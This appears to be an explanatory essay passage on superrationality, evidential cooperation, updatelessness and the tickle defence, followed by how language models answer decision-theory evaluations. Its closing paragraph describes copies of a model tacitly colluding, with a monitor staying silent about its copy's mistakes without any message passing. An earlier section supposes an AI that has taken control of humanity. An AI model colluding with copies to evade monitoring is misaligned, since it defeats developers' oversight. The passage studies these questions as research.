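Oesterheld defends that judgement by arguing that the agents in a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match, so three or more agents can't all be opposites of one another. Suppose 1,000 similarly placed agents each cooperate half the time. The average correlation between them can be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/999. On average, then, learning that one agent cooperates rather than defects can raise the expected number of other cooperators by as much as 999 but lower it by at most 1. Because this limit applies to the average, an unusual agent could still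 be negatively correlated with most of the others.

### Knowing what distant agents want

A furniture maker knows that its partner wants an honest report. A distant civilisation can't tell anyone what it wants. Oesterheld lists several conditions that cooperation with it would have to meet:

- The agents judge acts by their consequences, and they care about consequences in parts of the universe they will never see.
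- They can form a reasonable idea of one another's values.
- They have the means to help those values, at a cost that is small compared with the benefit.

Oesterheld suggests studying biological and cultural evolution to learn what distant beings probably value. Mistakes about those values raise the threshold for cooperation. If agents guess correctly only one time in ten, and wrong guesses do no good, the necessary gap is ten times as large.

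The benefits that different agents provide must also add up. Suppose an agent only wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere. A million civilisations that each produced a proof would benefit this agent no more than one would. Oesterheld notes that the assumption that benefits add up is more natural for agents in different parts of the universe than for people who interact, but that it doesn't hold for every goal.

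In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld points out that an agent may have reason to help a civilisation that can never help it in return, because others in a similar position may then be more likely to help the agent. The agent doesn't need to check whether they do. It only needs to know, before deciding, that they reason as it does.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the 2017 paper, now calls the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Its *Overview* lists work on the idea up to 2025, but the organisation does not include it among its current research priorities.

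### Information that removes the correlation

Learning more about a partner can make cooperation safer when it rests on verification, but can remove the reason to cooperate when there is only correlation. Oesterheld illustrates the second case with a postal worker who reads the players' postcards in the 20-player game and is almost always right about how they will answer. The postal worker tells a player who was about to cooperate that 18 of the other 19 will defect.

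The player now expects $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting, and its own choice reveals almost nothing new about the others. If the postal worker tells every player something similar, they all have reason to defect, and the prediction comes true. A player who learns that all 19 others are cooperating also has reason to defect, because defecting pays $43 instead of $38.

Oesterheld's remedy is *updatelessness*, which means doing what one would have committed to before receiving the information. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. Committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. An updateless player pays anyway, and by the same reasoning it ignores the postal worker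 and cooperates.

Oesterheld applies superrationality to distant civilisations partly because agents that never interact have no messages from each other to ignore. People on Earth usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

### The tickle defence

Knowledge of oneself can have the same effect as knowledge of others. The point comes from an old objection to evidential reasoning. In an example that Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study traces the difference to a gene that causes both abscesses and gum-chewing. Chewing gum in fact protects people:

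| | Carriers who die | Non-carriers who die |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

As in the earlier smoking example, an evidential reasoner would supposedly give up gum because chewing it is evidence of having the gene. The *tickle defence* is the objection that the gene presumably works through a craving, the "tickle", which people can notice. Someone who feels the craving already has that evidence. Whether they then chew, after considering the two studies, reveals nothing more about the gene, so an evidential reasoner chews.

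This defends evidential reasoning against the objection, but it could also remove the reason to cooperate with a similar agent. The embedded agent described earlier thought that it and its partner shared a disposition to cooperate either 90% or 10% of the time, which gave a gap of 0.64. If the Lisbon agent could detect which disposition the two share before choosing, its choice would give it no further evidence about Hanoi's, so the gap would be zero and the agent would defect.

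Imperfect self-knowledge does less damage. If the Lisbon agent identifies its disposition correctly 80% of the time, the gap is still 0.53. At 95%, it falls to 0.25, below the threshold of 1/3.

In reply, Oesterheld distinguishes an outside cause, such as the gene, from a shared calculation, as functional decision theorists do. An agent may notice its inclinations while it is still reasoning, but it can't know its conclusion until it gets there. Spohn's version of causal decision theory and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, both use this distinction. Agents that follow either theory chew the gum and cooperate with their copies.

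The reply is strongest for exact copies that reason deterministically. Two language-model agents with different instructions may share general inclinations without performing the same calculation. In that case, the tickle defence would apply to part of their correlation if they knew themselves well enough. Blandfort and Pawar's experiments suggest that current models have little special knowledge of themselves, so much of the correlation may survive the defence.

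Oesterheld notes that someone who acts for a particular reason learns nothing from this about people who don't care about that reason. An agent that cooperates because it accepts the argument for superrationality therefore learns something about other agents that accept it, but nothing about a model like GPT-5.4 mini, which defected even when the prompt described its partner as completely similar.

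### Excuses and unequal roles

A player who accepts superrationality might still look for an exception for themselves. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis, who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about that name, but one called Dana may think of the same trick with her own, so Dennis's defection is evidence that others have found excuses to defect too.

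The strength of that evidence depends on how many players look for excuses. Suppose each other player's probability of defecting is higher by *h* if Dennis defects than if he cooperates. Defecting gains him $5 and is associated with an average loss of $38*h*, so it pays when *h* is below 13%. If almost nobody else thinks as Dennis does, superrationality gives him little reason to cooperate. But Dennis may want to believe that almost nobody does, and so may everyone else who is looking for an excuse to defect.

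Agents in different roles face a harder problem, because they may not have matching choices. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players who reason alike but can't communicate may send each other cake.

| Player | Taste | Has at first | Has after one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
| 2 | Likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
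| 3 | Likes both equally | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |

The exchange leaves everyone better off, but infinitely many other exchanges would too. If player 1 sends some strawberry cake, it is unclear what this suggests about what player 2 will send. Without a matching act, the players can't calculate a dependence gap.

Oesterheld proposes that all players maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, with impartial weights. Each player could work out this plan alone, but they would first have to measure their enjoyment of cake on a common scale. Player 2's preferences are the same whether we score strawberry cake as 4 and vanilla as 1, or as 400 and 100, but the second scale gives player 2 a hundred times as much weight in the sum. Players who choose different scales will follow different plans and have no way to discover the mistake.

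### Whether such agents would be kind

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Nate Soares calls it a common confusion to think that advanced AI systems using functional decision theory would therefore treat each other, and perhaps people, generously. One of his examples is Will Eden's suggestion that an AI interested only in making something like paperclips might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

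A functional reasoner cooperates to get more of what it wants. Like PrudentBot, it has no reason to reward partners that would cooperate anyway. If an AI has already taken control and humanity has nothing it wants, the benefit *b* is zero, so no correlation is strong enough to make sparing people worthwhile.

Even if weaker beings can't repay an AI for sparing them, someone else might. By Oesterheld's argument about helping without repayment, the AI could have reason to spare them because doing so would be evidence that stronger agents elsewhere spare beings with its own goals. Updatelessness adds another reason. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. If the strong give up 1 to provide the weak with 3, a commitment to do this is worth 1 on average. An updateless agent would honour the commitment even after learning that it was strong.

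These replies work only if the AI's choice is correlated with those of stronger agents, those agents can provide what it values, and it is willing to disregard its knowledge that it is already strong. Humanity would also compete for the AI's help against every other civilisation whose wishes take fewer resources to satisfy.

Competition may not produce such agents either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent can maximise its expected payoff by the standards of one of these theories without gaining more resources than others. When distant agents cooperate, any benefit to an agent's values may arise far away, while a local rival that gives nothing away keeps all its resources.

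### What language models believe

Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset in 2024 that tests how language models reason about such problems. Some questions measure capability, for example by asking what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Others measure attitude by asking what one should do when causal and evidential reasoning lead to different acts. More capable models tended to favour the evidential answer, and Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

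Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces the finding in newer models. It also reports that when a model spent more computation on its answer, both its capability and its agreement with evidential decision theory rose, so the link doesn't come only from differences between models.

It is less clear that the models have become evidential reasoners. In comments on the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, people who worked on the dataset explain that evidential and functional decision theory agree on almost all its questions. Few of the questions resemble the gum problem, partly because of the tickle defence. A trend towards functional decision theory would therefore look nearly the same on this dataset as a trend towards evidential decision theory.

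Anthropic looked for the difference in Mythos 5's written reasoning. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory would recommend.

| The model's conclusion | Transcripts | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Functional and evidential theory agree, against causal theory | 90 | Their shared answer every time |
| Functional and causal theory agree, against evidential theory | 12 | The functional answer 10 times |

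In one of the 12, a letter asks for money, and a perfect predictor has set things up so that paying would be evidence that no scandal has occurred. The model chose not to pay. These figures suggest a preference for functional decision theory, but they rely on the model's own account of what the theory recommends, because the dataset has no expert answers for it. Anthropic adds that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its answers.

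The evidence for Opus 4.7 points less clearly in that direction. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* went through 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with the evidential answer. The commenter thought functional and evidential theory give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for functional theory can't explain the disagreement there. On one question, a disguised version of the smoking problem described earlier, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, which both theories reject if one accepts the tickle defence. According to the post, Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses evidential decision theory.

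The commenter had set aside 16 other questions that measure more than a preference between theories. One is whether an assistant must warn a programmer that the programmer's AI agent will learn to behave in line with causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered no each time, which counts as a causal answer, but the model may just have seen no need for a warning.

### Stated views and actual choices

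A model that favours cooperating with its twin when asked a philosophical question may not cooperate when it is playing for points. Nearly all the models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. The dataset measures opinions about described cases, and nobody has yet shown how well those opinions predict a model's own choice against a copy that it can't see or contact.

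Training could push a model's opinions and behaviour in different directions. Models learn many of their opinions from text, while reinforcement learning shapes their actions. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning may favour causal reasoning, because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which a common type of learning agent behaved much like a causal reasoner, and other work on training methods that lead to evidential behaviour. They note that philosophers offer little guidance on how to build an agent that learns to cooperate with its copies.

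Developers may not want their models to cooperate in this way. According to Anthropic, models with evidential leanings might cooperate better among themselves without any direct interaction, which could make it harder to use such a model to monitor its own copies. If a monitor expects the copy it watches to overlook its mistakes in return, they might both stay silent without having agreed to do so, even if the developer blocks every message between them.
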